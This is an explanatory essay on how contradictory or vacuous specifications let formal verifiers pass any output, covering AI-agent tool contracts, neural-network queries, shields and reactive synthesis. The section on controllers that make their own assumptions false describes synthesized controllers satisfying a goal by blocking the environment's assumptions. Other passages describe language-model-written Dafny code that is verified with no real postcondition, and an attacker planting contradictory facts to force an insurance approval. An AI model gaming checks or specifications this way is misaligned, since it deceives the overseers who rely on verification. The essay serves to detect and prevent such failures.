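# Contradictory safety specifications in formal verification: the principle of explosion and what relevance logic can do about it

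## Specifications, verifiers and why a contradiction proves everything

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, carried out mostly by computer, to establish that a system behaves as its specification demands. The specification is a set of formal statements, and the proof is only as good as those statements. Rushby (1993), in *Formal Methods and the Certification of Critical Systems*, a guide for people who certify aircraft software, describes correctness as conformity with "requirements, specifications, and expectations" and counts mistakes in a specification among the faults that make systems fail. A contradiction is one such mistake. In classical logic, which most verification tools use, a contradiction entails every statement. This is called the principle of explosion, and it means that a verifier reasoning from contradictory premises can prove any output acceptable.

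### Requirements, assumptions and entailment

A specification contains requirements, which the verifier must show to be true of the system or its output, and assumptions, which the verifier takes as given while it does so.

Requirements and assumptions both appear in *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a framework for AI agents that carry out tasks by calling tools, such as an airline's booking functions. The agent first writes a plan, and Soteria turns the plan into conditions that Dafny, an automated verifier, must prove before any tool runs. Each tool has a contract. A payment tool, for instance, may require a positive amount and a valid payment method (its precondition) and guarantee a confirmation number (its postcondition). The precondition is a requirement, so Dafny must prove that it holds wherever the plan calls the tool. The postcondition is an assumption, which Dafny takes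 as true when reasoning about later steps. If a tool breaks its postcondition when the plan runs, Soteria aborts the task because the proof relied on a false assumption. Soteria also has policy rules, which are requirements on every possible run of the plan. One such rule is that the agent may cancel a reservation only after checking that the passenger has not yet flown any part of it.

Rules can also serve as assumptions. Peer and Stabinger (2025), in *ATA*, describe an agent that decides insurance claims. A language model translates the policy document (20 to 50 pages in their tests) into logical rules once, and a human expert can correct them. For each new claim, a language model extracts the facts from the customer's text. The agent takes the rules and facts together as assumptions and has to determine whether "this claim is covered" follows from them.

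Classical logic defines "follows" in terms of situations. A situation is one complete way things might be, with a value for everything the statements mention. Statements are consistent, or satisfiable, if at least one situation makes them all true. "The fare is above 50" and "the fare is below 90" are consistent because a fare of 70 fits both. "The fare is above 50" and "the fare is below 30" are inconsistent, even though neither is the explicit negation of the other. A conclusion follows from premises, or the premises entail it, if it is true in every situation that makes all the premises true. Equivalently, there is no counterexample, which is a situation where all the premises are true and the conclusion is false.

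### Proof by refuting the opposite

There are usually infinitely many situations to check, so a verifier searches for a counterexample instead of going through them one at a time. To prove a goal, it adds the negation of the goal to the assumptions and passes them all to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether formulas about numbers, arrays and similar data can all be true together. If they can, the solver returns "sat", usually with a situation that makes them true, which is a counterexample to the goal. If they cannot, no counterexample exists, so the solver returns "unsat" and the verifier reports "verified". On hard problems, the solver may fail to decide and return "unknown".

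Suppose a plan refunds a fare minus a fee, and the refund tool has the precondition that the amount is positive. The assumptions are that the fare is at least 100 dollars and the fee is at most 40. The verifier adds the negated goal, that the fare minus the fee is zero or less. No two numbers satisfy all three statements, so the solver returns "unsat" and the call passes. If the fee could be as high as 100 dollars, the solver would return "sat" with a fare and fee of 100 dollars each, a case the programmer forgot, in which the refund is zero.

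Now suppose a colleague uses an old price list to add the assumption that every fare is below 80 dollars. The solver still returns "unsat", and it would do so even if the goal were that the refund exceeds a million dollars or that it is negative. The assumptions about the fare already contradict each other, so the set stays unsatisfiable whatever negated goal is added. A proof that succeeds only for this reason is called vacuous, and the answer "unsat" alone does not show whether a proof is vacuous or real.

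The same thing happens with ordinary program code. *VerusEval* (2026), an evaluation of specifications that language models write for the code verifier Verus, notes that if a function's precondition is unsatisfiable, any program meets the specification. No input satisfies the precondition, so there is no permitted input on which the program could fail.

Some systems guard against this. *Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains language models to reason by writing solver queries. It counts a claim as entailed only if the premises are satisfiable and the premises plus the negated claim are not. The decision rule that Peer and Stabinger state for insurance claims includes only the second condition. To prove that a customer, Alice, is covered, their agent adds "Alice is not covered" to the rules and facts. A result of "unsat" means she is covered, and "sat" means she is not.

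### Two derivations of explosion

One might suspect that all this is an accident of how solvers work, which a better-designed tool would avoid. Explosion has a proof, though, and the proof uses only steps that most people accept without a second thought. C. I. Lewis, the American philosopher who founded modern modal logic, published it with C. H. Langford in 1932. Let A be any statement for which the premises give both A and its denial, and let B be anything you like:

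1. A. (premise)
2. A or B. (from 1: an "or" statement is true if either side is)
3. Not A. (premise)
4. Therefore B. (from 2 and 3: one side is false, so the other must be true)

The proof in Bennett's *Entailment* (1969) has five lines because it starts from the single premise "A and not A" and first splits it into "A" and "not A". People use the last step, disjunctive syllogism, when they know their keys are in the coat or the car, don't find them in the coat, and conclude that they are in the car. The argument is much older than Lewis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) credits it to the twelfth-century logician William of Soissons, and Enrico Donato, in The Reasoner (2022), reconstructs a version that Alexander Neckam recorded around 1200.

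B need have nothing to do with A, which people find hard to accept. Anyone who wants to avoid concluding B has to say which step fails or deny that valid steps always chain together into a valid argument. Relevance logics usually reject the step that uses disjunctive syllogism.

A blunter solution would be to rule that nothing follows from a contradiction. Bennett objects that people often start from premises without knowing whether they are consistent, and find out that they are not by deriving something impossible from them. Banning inference from contradictory premises would rule out this method of discovery. The objection is especially strong for verification, where the set sent to the solver is contradictory whenever the goal follows. Every successful proof by refutation therefore starts from a contradictory set, so a blanket ban would block the verifier's sound proofs as well as its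 mistakes.

The second derivation uses only the definition of entailment. Premises entail B unless some situation makes all the premises true and B false. If the premises contradict one another, no situation makes them all true, so there is no counterexample and the premises entail B. The argument works for any B because it uses nothing about B's content.

This second route matters more for a solver, which doesn't need to derive "A or B" to reach its answer. It searches for a situation that satisfies everything it was given, establishes that none exists, and stops. Rejecting a line of Lewis's proof therefore doesn't by itself change any of a verifier's verdicts. That would require changing what the verifier counts as a situation or as a proof.

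The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same problem in databases that a computer draws inferences from. Contradictions enter these databases through typing errors or because the data come from several sources. Hidden contradictions then produce spurious answers to queries, and no general algorithm can find them all.

### Rules that contradict each other only on some inputs

Most safety rules are conditional: if a certain condition holds, the agent does a certain thing. Whether such rules contradict each other depends on what "if" means in the logic. Classical logic uses the material conditional, on which "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so it amounts to "not both A and not-B". As a result, a false statement implies every statement, and every statement implies a true one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Clarence Irving Lewis* lists these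 odd results among the things that dissatisfied Lewis with the logic of his day. For example, "if the moon is made of cheese, the refund is correct" is true whatever the refund. The material conditional is still an attractive reading of rules, because a rule about refunds should not count as broken on a day when nobody asks for one.

Consider an agent that looks after customer accounts under two rules:

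- If the user requests erasure, the agent erases the user's data.
- If there is a legal hold on the data, the agent does not erase them.

A legal hold is an instruction to preserve records because a court or an investigator may need them. Both rules are sensible, and a company could easily get the first from its privacy team and the second from its lawyers. There are four kinds of input.

| Erasure request? | Legal hold? | What both rules allow |
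|---|---|---|
| No | No | Erase or keep |
| Yes | No | Erase |
| No | Yes | Keep |
| Yes | Yes | Nothing |

The verifier treats the two rules as assumptions, adds the facts of the case, and tries to prove the agent's proposed action. No contradiction arises in the first three rows. In the fourth, the request and the first rule give "the agent erases the data", while the hold and the second rule give "the agent does not erase the data". Lewis's proof then works as before. The agent erases the data, so either it erases the data or this payment is approved. But it does not erase the data, so this payment is approved.

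No rule mentions payments. The verifier adds "this payment is not approved" to the rules and facts, the solver returns "unsat", and the verifier reports that it has proved the payment is approved. If the goal had been to prove that the payment is *not* approved, the verifier would have proved that too.

The two rules would have passed a consistency test before they were put into service. A solver needs to find only one situation in which both rules are true, such as a customer with no request and no hold. Both rules can be true in each of the first three rows of the table. The contradiction arises only when the facts from the fourth row are added to the rules, and a check of the rules alone doesn't include those facts.

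The material conditional makes this a general weakness of such checks. Any set of if-then rules is consistent as long as all the "if" parts can be false at once, because each rule is then true by default. Even "if the user requests erasure, erase" and "if the user requests erasure, do not erase" pass the test together. That pair entails that no user ever requests erasure. In the same way, the two original rules entail that no erasure request coincides with a legal hold. Neither the privacy team nor the legal team meant to assert that, and it is false as soon as a customer under a legal hold requests erasure.

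Some rules always conflict. "The agent erases every account record after thirty days" and "the agent never erases an account record" cannot both be true once an account is thirty days old, and a check that includes this fact finds the conflict before the system goes live. If nobody runs the check, the verifier will approve everything once an account reaches that age, and somebody will probably notice. A conflict that depends on the input is harder to find. Rushby points out that not every fault produces an immediate failure, and in this case the verifier may give correct verdicts for years before it fails on the rare customer who has both a request and a hold.

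Insurance claims have the same structure. The policies that Peer and Stabinger formalize contain rules that grant coverage and rules that exclude it, scattered over many pages. If the translation keeps an exclusion as a separate rule that concludes "not covered", which their rule format permits, then a claim that meets both a coverage rule and an exclusion contradicts the policy. The solver returns "unsat", and under the decision rule as they state it the customer is covered. If the translation instead writes the exclusion into the coverage rule as a condition, there is no contradiction. So whether an excluded claim gets paid may depend on how the exclusion is translated, and an expert checking each rule separately against its paragraph in the policy could reasonably approve either version.

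The facts alone can also contradict each other. Peer and Stabinger note that customers' accounts of events are sometimes inconsistent. They also argue that an attacker who manipulated the language model could at worst alter the facts that reach the prover, not add new rules. But because of explosion, an attacker who got the model to record both that Alice was ill and that she was not could prove coverage without knowing any of the policy's rules, unless something checked the facts for consistency first.

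## When a contradictory specification passes every output and when it fails every output

Every system fails a specification whose requirements contradict each other, because no system can meet them all. But if the contradiction is in the assumptions, every system passes.

Let A stand for all the assumptions together, R for all the requirements together, and S for a description of what the system does. Write ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not". The verifier sends the solver the formula

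A ∧ S ∧ ¬R

and the system passes if the solver returns "unsat".

If A is contradictory, so is the whole formula, so the solver returns "unsat" and the system passes, whatever S and R are. If R is contradictory, ¬R is always true and adds nothing to the formula. The formula then reduces to A ∧ S, which is true whenever the system runs under the assumptions, so the solver returns "sat" and the system fails. For example, every refund program passes if the specification assumes that every fare is above 50 dollars and below 30, and every program fails if it instead requires every refund to be above 50 dollars and below 30. If A and R are both contradictory, every program passes, because a contradictory A is enough to make the formula unsatisfiable.

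The assumptions A and the system S can also contradict each other even when each is consistent alone. No run of the system then satisfies the assumptions, so the system passes.

Conflicting requirements are also easier to find than conflicting assumptions. If requirements conflict only on certain inputs, the solver returns one of those inputs as a counterexample, and the specification's author can see what went wrong. Assumptions that conflict only on certain inputs remove those inputs from the check, so the solver reports nothing about them.

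This asymmetry appears in *Safe Autoformalization* (2026), a paper on translating ordinary language into logic. The paper looks for formulas that are sufficient for a statement (the formula and the context entail the statement) and formulas that are necessary for it (the statement and the context entail the formula). A formula that contradicts the context, which the paper calls vacuous, is sufficient for every statement. A vacuous formula cannot be necessary for a statement that is consistent with the context, because the statement would then contradict the context too. The paper's definitions exclude vacuous candidates, but its implementation does not run the satisfiability check that would find them.

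### Policy rules

Suppose a company's assistant checks a rule base before each action. One rule allows staff accounts to export files, and another forbids contractor accounts from doing so. Dana has just moved from contract work to a permanent job and is on both lists. The facts about Dana now contradict the rules, whatever the assistant is about to do for her. Whether the solver passes or fails every action depends on the query the programmer chose.

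| Question about an output | Formula sent to the solver | Response to "unsat" | Result for Dana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the rules entail that it is allowed? | rules ∧ facts ∧ ¬allowed | Approve | Every output passes |
| Do the rules entail that it is forbidden? | rules ∧ facts ∧ ¬forbidden | Block | Every output fails |
| Can the output and the rules be true together? | rules ∧ facts ∧ output | Block | Every output fails |

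The solver returns "unsat" in all three rows. Peer and Stabinger's insurance agent, which needs a proof that a claim is covered, uses the design in the top row.

A checker that approves an output only if it can prove the output is allowed is normally cautious, because it blocks anything the rules don't mention. A checker that blocks an output only if it can prove the output is forbidden is normally lax, because it approves anything the rules overlook. But in classical logic, contradictory rules prove every output both allowed and forbidden, so the cautious checker approves everything Dana's assistant does and the lax one blocks it all.

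*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) calls a rule "vacuously conflicting" if no behaviour can trigger it and still comply with the whole rule set. A rule set containing such a rule is worse than Dana's, in which a contractor who is not on the staff list triggers the contractor rule without any conflict.

### Programs and the routines they call

Certora's *Vacuity*, a documentation page for a tool that verifies smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), gives an example of an impossible precondition. A rule requires x to be greater than y and y to be greater than x, then asserts "false", which no program can make true. The tool marks the rule as verified unless its extra check for impossible preconditions is on.

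Another of Certora's examples is easier to write by accident. A contract keeps a balance for each user, and a function subtracts an amount from it. The rule requires the amount to be larger than the balance, calls the function, and again asserts "false". The balance cannot hold a negative number, so the contract cancels the call. But by default the tool checks only runs in which no call is cancelled. No run satisfies both the rule's requirement and this default, so the rule passes without showing what happens when somebody overdraws an account. If the rule is set to include cancelled calls, it can assert what the author presumably meant, that the call always fails, and the tool verifies that properly.

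An impossible postcondition causes the same problem wherever a program calls the routine. Dafny is the verifier that checks agents' plans in Soteria, and Dafny's developers illustrate this with a routine called Find, which is meant to return the position of a value in a list.

1. Find receives a list, a value, and two positions called start and end. Its preconditions are that start and end are both less than the length of the list. Its postcondition is that the returned position, i, lies strictly between start and end.
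2. Another routine creates the list 42, 43 and calls Find to look for 43, with start 0 and end 1.
3. Dafny checks the preconditions. The list has length 2, and both 0 and 1 are less than 2, so the call is legal.
4. Find has no body yet, so Dafny has no code to compare with the postcondition. It assumes that 0 < i < 1. Positions are whole numbers, and no whole number lies between 0 and 1.
5. The calling routine asserts that the element at position i is 42. Dafny adds the negation, that the element is not 42, to assumptions that are already contradictory. The solver returns "unsat" and the assertion passes.

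A search for 43 should obviously not return 42. Dafny would have accepted 7 as well.

The postcondition looks reasonable and can often be met. For a list of three elements, with start 0 and end 2, it leaves i = 1. But no value of i satisfies it when start and end are equal or adjacent, and the preconditions allow both cases. If a programmer now wrote a body for Find, Dafny would require it to meet the postcondition and would reject every version that returned a result, since none could return a whole number between 0 and 1. Yet the same postcondition lets Dafny accept every claim about the caller.

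Dafny's developers say that such contradictions are particularly easy to write for external code and for code that does not exist yet. An agent's tools are external code, so nobody will write a body for them that exposes the contradiction. Soteria would abort the task at the first call with an impossible postcondition, but the tool would already have run, and the payment or cancellation may have gone through.

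An impossible precondition is the extreme case of one that is too strong. *Spec-Harness* (2026) evaluates specifications written by language models, scoring each precondition on whether it admits the inputs on which the program works and whether it excludes those on which the program fails. An impossible precondition would get full marks for exclusion and none for admission. If a precondition is too strong but can still be satisfied, the specification sets no requirements for the valid inputs that the precondition wrongly excludes.

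### Neural networks and empty input regions

Verifying a neural network usually means checking one region of its inputs at a time. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) gives the standard form of the problem, which is to decide whether a network N has an input x for which P(x) and Q(N(x)) both hold, where P is a condition on inputs and Q is a condition on outputs. P states the assumptions, and Q is the negation of the desired property. If no input satisfies P, then no such x exists, and the network passes regardless of its outputs.

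Take a network that recommends a rate of descent to an aircraft. Its designers want to show that between 200 and 300 metres it never recommends more than 5 metres per second, but somebody swaps the two bounds. In VNN-LIB, the common language for such queries, the result looks like this, apart from an opening line that gives the version:

```
(declare-network advisor
  (declare-input X real [1,2])
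  (declare-output Y real [1,1]))

(assert (>= X[0,0] 300.0))
(assert (<= X[0,0] 200.0))
(assert (> Y[0,0] 5.0))
```

X[0,0] is the altitude and Y[0,0] is the recommended rate. The first two assertions define the region and the last is the negated property. No altitude is both at least 300 and at most 200, so the solver finds no counterexample and the network passes. Any network would pass, including one that recommended 1,000 metres per second at every altitude.

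The solver's answer to the query above, "unsat", is correct. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives the language a formal semantics in which a query is satisfiable if some input makes all its assertions true, and unsatisfiable otherwise. A solver with a machine-checked proof of correctness would therefore have to answer "unsat". The paper also adds a type system, which checks that a query refers to existing inputs and compares numbers of the same type. It does not catch the swapped bounds, because they satisfy both conditions.

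Anyone reading this query would notice that the bounds contradict each other. Empty regions are harder to see when conditions link several inputs, as linear constraints do. For example, x < y, y < z and z < x have no solution together, though any two of them do. Whether a region is empty can also depend on the type of number. No whole number lies strictly between 0 and 1, so a query with those bounds has an empty region if it declares the input as a whole number, but not if it declares it as a real number. Find's postcondition has the same problem.

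A contradictory requirement makes every network fail. Suppose the designers correct the region but require a rate that is at least 5 and at most 3. The negated requirement, that the rate is below 5 or above 3, is true of every number, so any altitude in the region is a counterexample.

There appears to be no published case of a learned policy passing verification because its input region was empty. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because an empty region produces the result the designers hoped for, which gives them no reason to investigate.

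### Consistent requirements that no controller can guarantee

In the cases so far, somebody writes a system and a verifier checks it. Reactive synthesis starts from the specification alone and computes a controller that satisfies it, or reports that none exists. The controller reads inputs from its environment, such as sensor readings or passengers' requests, and responds with outputs. A specification can be consistent even though no controller can satisfy it, because for every controller, some inputs lead to a violation.

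Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the two properties by who chooses the values. Write x for the inputs, y for the outputs, and R(x, y) for "the outputs y meet the requirements when the inputs are x". For a single step:

- The requirements are satisfiable if there is some x and some y for which R(x, y) is true.
- They are realizable if for every x there is some y for which R(x, y) is true.

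Contradictory requirements are not even satisfiable. The two rules about erasure requests and legal holds are satisfiable but unrealizable.

When requirements extend over time, a legal move at each step may not be enough, because the controller needs a strategy that works however the environment behaves. The manual for Spectra Tools, reactive synthesis software from Tel Aviv University, gives the example of a lift that serves four floors. The lift starts at the bottom, moves exactly one floor at each step, and must eventually reach the floor that a passenger has requested. These requirements are consistent, because a passenger might request the floor where the lift is about to arrive. But passengers may change their request at every step, so the environment can defeat any controller by always requesting a floor that is more than one move away. Spectra can compute this strategy and show it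 to the user. The manual's solution is to assume that a request stays the same until the lift has reached the requested floor.

First drafts of specifications often fail in this way. Alur, Moarref and Topcu, in *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications*, observe that many fail because they lack adequate assumptions about the environment, and they study how to add the missing ones automatically. An unrealizable specification is easy to notice because the tool produces no controller. Each added assumption makes the specification easier to satisfy, and contradictory assumptions would make it trivial to satisfy. An engineer who keeps adding assumptions until the tool succeeds therefore cannot tell from that success whether the last one was reasonable.

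*Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016) describes a milder case with a real robot. Its specification assumed that after the forklift turned, its distance sensor would report a clear path. Synthesis succeeded, and the researchers were satisfied with the controller when they inspected it. But when they ran it on the forklift, the forklift turned and stopped in a corner of the room, facing a second wall. The assumption was consistent but false in corners, so the controller's guarantees did not apply there.

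### Controllers that make their own assumptions false

In that corner the room made the assumption false, but a controller can also do this. A synthesis tool looks for a controller that satisfies "if A, then G", where A describes how the environment behaves and G is the goal. If this is read as a material conditional, a controller can satisfy it by achieving G or by preventing the environment from behaving as A describes. The assumptions are consistent when the controller starts, but its behaviour then creates the contradiction between A and S.

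Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare this with a football coach who promises the club's owners a win if no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning or by injuring a player shortly before the end, and either satisfies the conditional equally well. The paper credits the warning about controllers that behave this way to earlier work by Klein and Pnueli.

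In *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019) give an example in which slugs, a standard tool, produces a controller of this kind. A robot and a moving obstacle share a maze with two rows of three cells. Walls block movement between the rows except in the middle column, and the robot and obstacle cannot occupy the same cell. The robot must keep returning to the upper left and lower right corners forever. An obstacle that stayed in the middle column would make this impossible, so the specification assumes that the obstacle keeps returning to the lower left and upper right corners.

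The designers intend the robot to wait for the obstacle to pass, cross, and later do the same in the other direction. Instead, once the obstacle has gone up to the top row, the controller from slugs moves the robot into the lower left corner and keeps it there forever. The obstacle can then never return to that corner, so the assumption is false and the specification is satisfied, although the robot never visits the upper left corner. If the obstacle doesn't move at the start, the robot parks in the middle column with the same effect.

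Specifications that permit this are called non-well-separated. In a well-separated specification, no controller can force the environment to break its assumptions from any reachable state. The assumptions responsible can look harmless. Another forklift example, from the Spectra manual, assumes that the forklift will always find a station again and that its station sensor doesn't change while the motor is stopped. If a controller stops the motor between stations and never restarts it, the two assumptions can't both hold. Maoz and Ringert (2016) tested 79 specifications in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications* and found the problem to be common.

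*Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that uses a contradictory requirement. The tool replaces the real requirements with a goal that no controller can reach, then checks whether a controller can still satisfy the specification from some state that the environment can reach. If one can, it can only be doing so by breaking the assumptions.

Part of the problem disappears under a stricter reading of "if A, then G" that most tools for GR(1), a widely used class of specifications, already apply. Safety requirements say that something bad never happens, and liveness requirements say that something good keeps happening or eventually happens. On the stricter reading, a controller must respect its safety requirements at least until the environment has broken a safety assumption. (Bloem and colleagues call this "strict implication semantics", which has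 nothing to do with Lewis's strict implication.)

Their example is a server whose clients send requests for ever but never repeat a request before the server has granted it. If the server must grant each request at the next step, then on the ordinary reading it can satisfy the specification by granting nothing. Its clients then have to stop sending requests, which breaks the assumption that they send them for ever. The stricter reading rules this out because the server breaks its requirement before the clients break the assumption. But if the server only has to grant each request eventually, granting nothing satisfies the stricter reading too, because the server could always grant the request later and so never fails at any particular moment.

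Majumdar and colleagues add a condition called non-conflictingness, which requires that at every point in a run the environment can still continue in a way that fulfils its liveness assumptions. A robot that sits in the obstacle's corner for ever violates this condition, and their algorithm instead produces the plan the designers intended, with the same asymptotic running time as ordinary GR(1) synthesis. The condition can't be added to the specification as another requirement, because such requirements describe single runs, and a single run in which the obstacle stays away from its corner doesn't show whether it could have gone there. In *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert (2024) also compute controllers that keep every environment assumption achievable, even where they could block one.

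Robot builders still have to check for unwanted strategies. Conner and colleagues synthesise controllers for robots, including a quadcopter, whose actions can fail and need repeating. Under one way of formalizing retries, the synthesis tool slugs returned controllers that satisfied the specification but could get stuck in loops and never reach the goal. Conner and colleagues therefore check every controller for such loops before converting it into software for the robot.

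All these controllers came from synthesis algorithms, which search systematically for any strategy that satisfies the formula. There appears to be no published case of a learned policy that passed verification by making a formal assumption about its environment false. But a verifier that checked a learned policy against "if A, then G" would accept one that made A false.

### Shields with no permitted action

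A shield blocks a learned policy's unsafe actions before they reach the environment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes one arrangement in which the shield removes the actions that would violate the safety specification at each step and lets the policy choose among the rest. The safety rules are requirements on the action, so if they contradict each other, no action can satisfy them all and the shield removes every action.

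A shield can block every action even if its rules are consistent. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) note in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* that this may happen, leaving the policy stuck, when the shield's only instruction is to avoid bad states. They also require their shields to keep a goal reachable, which rules out actions that lead into dead ends.

In one documented case, Kim and colleagues used a common reinforcement learning algorithm (PPO) to train a robot to drive to a target among obstacles it had no map of. They added a shield with collision rules, which limited how far the robot could turn or move when its sensors detected something close. The shielded robot then tended to oscillate on the spot, so they added rules against loops, which forbid the robot to repeat a recent action in the same place. The shield divides the possible actions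 into cells and treats two actions in one cell as the same.

Each remembered action rules out a large share of the alternatives when there are few cells, and these exclusions accumulate when the memory is long. Kim and colleagues ran 500 test episodes for each combination without first checking that the rules were realizable, and counted the episodes in which the shield found no safe action.

| Past actions remembered | 3 cells | 5 cells | 30 cells |
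|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 288 | 6 | 0 |
| 100 | 336 | 30 | 0 |

The lower right entry is the most worrying. With 100 remembered actions and 30 cells, the shield found a safe action at every step of all 500 episodes, but a formal check then showed that the rules were unrealizable. The shield therefore permits no action in some states that the tests never reached.

Strictly speaking, the rules in this experiment are unrealizable, not contradictory, because in most states some action complies with all of them. A shield with contradictory rules would block the policy's first action in the first test, which may be why there seem to be no published reports of such a shield.

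Designers have to decide what a robot should do when its shield permits no action, because logic does not settle it. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) specifies four responses in a fixed order: brake to a stop, reverse to the last position where some action was permitted, search again for a plan among more candidates, and ask a human to take over. The paper also recommends that designers report how often the robot uses each response, because a robot that is safe only because it keeps stopping is of little use.

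Braking works as a default because a stationary robot usually breaks no rule. An agent that manages customer accounts may have no such default, since ignoring an erasure request leaves the data in place and breaks the erasure rule. If the programmer instead has the software run the policy's original action whenever the solver finds no permitted alternative, contradictory requirements make the shield allow every action, just as contradictory assumptions do.

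## Vacuous passes without a contradiction, and how common they are

A specification can pass without testing anything its author cared about, even if it contains no contradiction. Suppose a server must meet the requirement "the server eventually grants every request", but a configuration mistake stops requests from reaching it. The requirement holds because the server never receives a request that it could leave ungranted. The verifier is correct to pass it, but the pass doesn't show how the server treats requests. A search for contradictions finds nothing, because the assumptions and the requirement are consistent and the server runs normally.

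### Antecedent failure and vacuity

A requirement of the form "whenever A happens, B follows" passes if A never happens in the system, because a material conditional is true whenever its antecedent (the "if" part) is false. Derek Beatty and Randal Bryant described this problem, called antecedent failure, in a 1994 paper on verifying a microprocessor.

An engineer could look for antecedent failure by checking whether each "if" part ever becomes true. But a requirement can be idle in other ways. A server that issues grants all the time, without looking at its requests, also meets the requirement above, and there the "if" part does become true. In 1997 Ilan Beer and three colleagues at IBM studied a more general notion, vacuity, which covers both servers. Write φ for the specification, M for the system and ψ for some part of φ. Write φ[ψ ← ξ] for the result of putting the formula ξ in place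 of ψ. Then ψ does not affect φ in M if, for every formula ξ,

M satisfies φ[ψ ← ξ] exactly when M satisfies φ.

A system M satisfies a requirement φ vacuously if it satisfies φ and some part of φ does not affect whether φ holds in M. For example, a server that never receives requests vacuously satisfies "whenever the server receives a request, the server eventually grants it". The requirement would still hold if any other claim replaced "the server eventually grants it".

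Nobody can try every ξ, but the least favourable one settles the matter. A stricter "then" part can only make a conditional harder to satisfy, so if the requirement survives with "false" in that position, it survives with anything. For the "if" part the least favourable replacement is "true", which makes the conditional apply at every moment. A tool therefore needs only one extra verification run for each part it tests. (A part that occurs several times in different roles needs a more elaborate check.) Here are the two replacements for three servers:

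| Server | "Then" part becomes "false": no request ever arrives | "If" part becomes "true": a grant always comes, requested or not |
|---|---|---|
| Receives no requests and grants nothing | Holds, so the pass is vacuous | Fails |
| Receives requests but grants constantly without reading them | Fails | Holds, so the pass is vacuous |
| Receives requests on some runs and grants only those | Fails | Fails |

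Only the third server passes in the way the author intended. In 1999, Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi extended the method to CTL*, a much more expressive temporal logic. They also generalized another idea from the IBM work, that a tool should accompany a pass with an "interesting witness", a run that satisfies the requirement non-vacuously. For the third server, that could be a run where a request arrives and a grant follows, but the first server has no such run.

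A vacuous proof is the extreme case, because the verifier would accept even "false" in place of the whole requirement. A vacuity check therefore also detects contradictory assumptions, but a consistency check detects the idle server only if someone adds "a request arrives" to the assumptions.

### Requirements that make each other idle

In the server's case the mistake was in the system's environment. Dana Fisman, Kupferman, Sarai Sheinvald-Faragy and Vardi showed in 2008 that one can also check for vacuity before any system exists. They call a specification inherently vacuous if every system that satisfies it satisfies it vacuously. An example is "the agent eventually answers every complaint, and no complaint ever arrives". An agent that satisfies this never receives a complaint, so the part about answering plays no role.

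In 2011, Amalinda Post, Jochen Hoenicke and Andreas Podelski studied sets of real-time requirements and called a requirement vacuous within a set if, given the others, it is equivalent to a simpler one. Their standard example is "if A then B" alongside "not A". The two are consistent, because any system in which A never happens satisfies both, but the first adds no constraint beyond the second. Nobody would write both in one sentence, but the two requirements often come from different people.

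The company with the account agent might add the requirement "if a customer under a legal hold requests erasure, the agent alerts a lawyer", while its web team separately requires that no customer under a legal hold can submit an erasure request. Both requirements are reasonable, but together they let an agent with no code for alerting anyone pass verification. The company would find out only when the web team changed its request form.

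The definition also catches one kind of conflict that an ordinary consistency check misses. For example, given the rule "if the user requests erasure, do not erase", the rule "if the user requests erasure, erase" is equivalent to the simpler statement "the user does not request erasure", so Post, Hoenicke and Podelski's test would flag it. The test would not flag the conflict between the erasure rule and the legal-hold rule, because vacuity concerns parts of a specification that never matter, and this conflict affects only customers with both a request and a hold. The erasure rule still applies to customers with only a request, and the legal-hold rule to those with only a hold, so neither reduces to a simpler statement.

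### How often hardware specifications passed vacuously

The best-known figure on vacuity comes from Beer and his IBM colleagues. In their experience, about 20% of specifications typically passed vacuously during the first formal verification runs of a new hardware design, and these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment.

The 20% figure summarizes practical experience at one company in the 1990s. It applies to first runs, when mistakes are most common, so it doesn't mean that 20% of the specifications of finished chips were vacuous. But it shows that even expert engineers often got vacuous passes and needed a tool to notice them.

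The claim that vacuity always signals a problem did not last. Ten years later, Shoham Ben-David, one of the four authors from 1997, wrote with Fisman and Sitvanit Ruah that verification engineers did not regard every vacuity found in practice as a problem. Suppose a requirement says that each request leads to a grant or an error message, and the design never produces errors. The requirement still holds if "an error message" is replaced with "false", so the pass is vacuous by definition, but the engineer is probably happy that the design produces no errors. Ben-David, Fisman and Ruah proposed a narrower notion, temporal antecedent failure, in which the situation that should trigger a requirement never fully occurs. In their experience, this kind of vacuity always indicated a problem, and detecting it took much less computation.

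So a count of vacuous passes overstates the number of mistakes unless somebody checks which part of the specification is idle. The studies of generated code have a similar problem, because the things easiest to count are also only signs of a bad specification.

### Generated code with no postcondition

Language models now write specifications as well as programs, and a verifier can accept their work for several bad reasons. The specification may state no requirement on the program's output, it may be so weak that wrong outputs also satisfy it, or its preconditions may contradict each other. A weak specification need not be vacuous in Beer's sense. "The result is at least zero" is a weak specification for a program that finds the largest number in a list, but every part of it affects whether the program passes.

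Missing requirements are the easiest of these to measure, since one only has to look for a postcondition. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) did this in *Verified but Vacuous* for an existing method of generating code, in which Claude Opus 4.7 writes each program in Dafny, Dafny verifies it, and a compiler turns it into Python. They ran the method ten times on every problem in three collections of programming exercises, then counted how many accepted programs had a postcondition and how many had one that used a predicate or function defined in the accompanying specification file.

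| Collection | Attempts | Accepted by Dafny | Accepted programs with any postcondition | Accepted programs with a postcondition that uses the specification's definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1,640 | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 2,280 | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 10,550 | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% |

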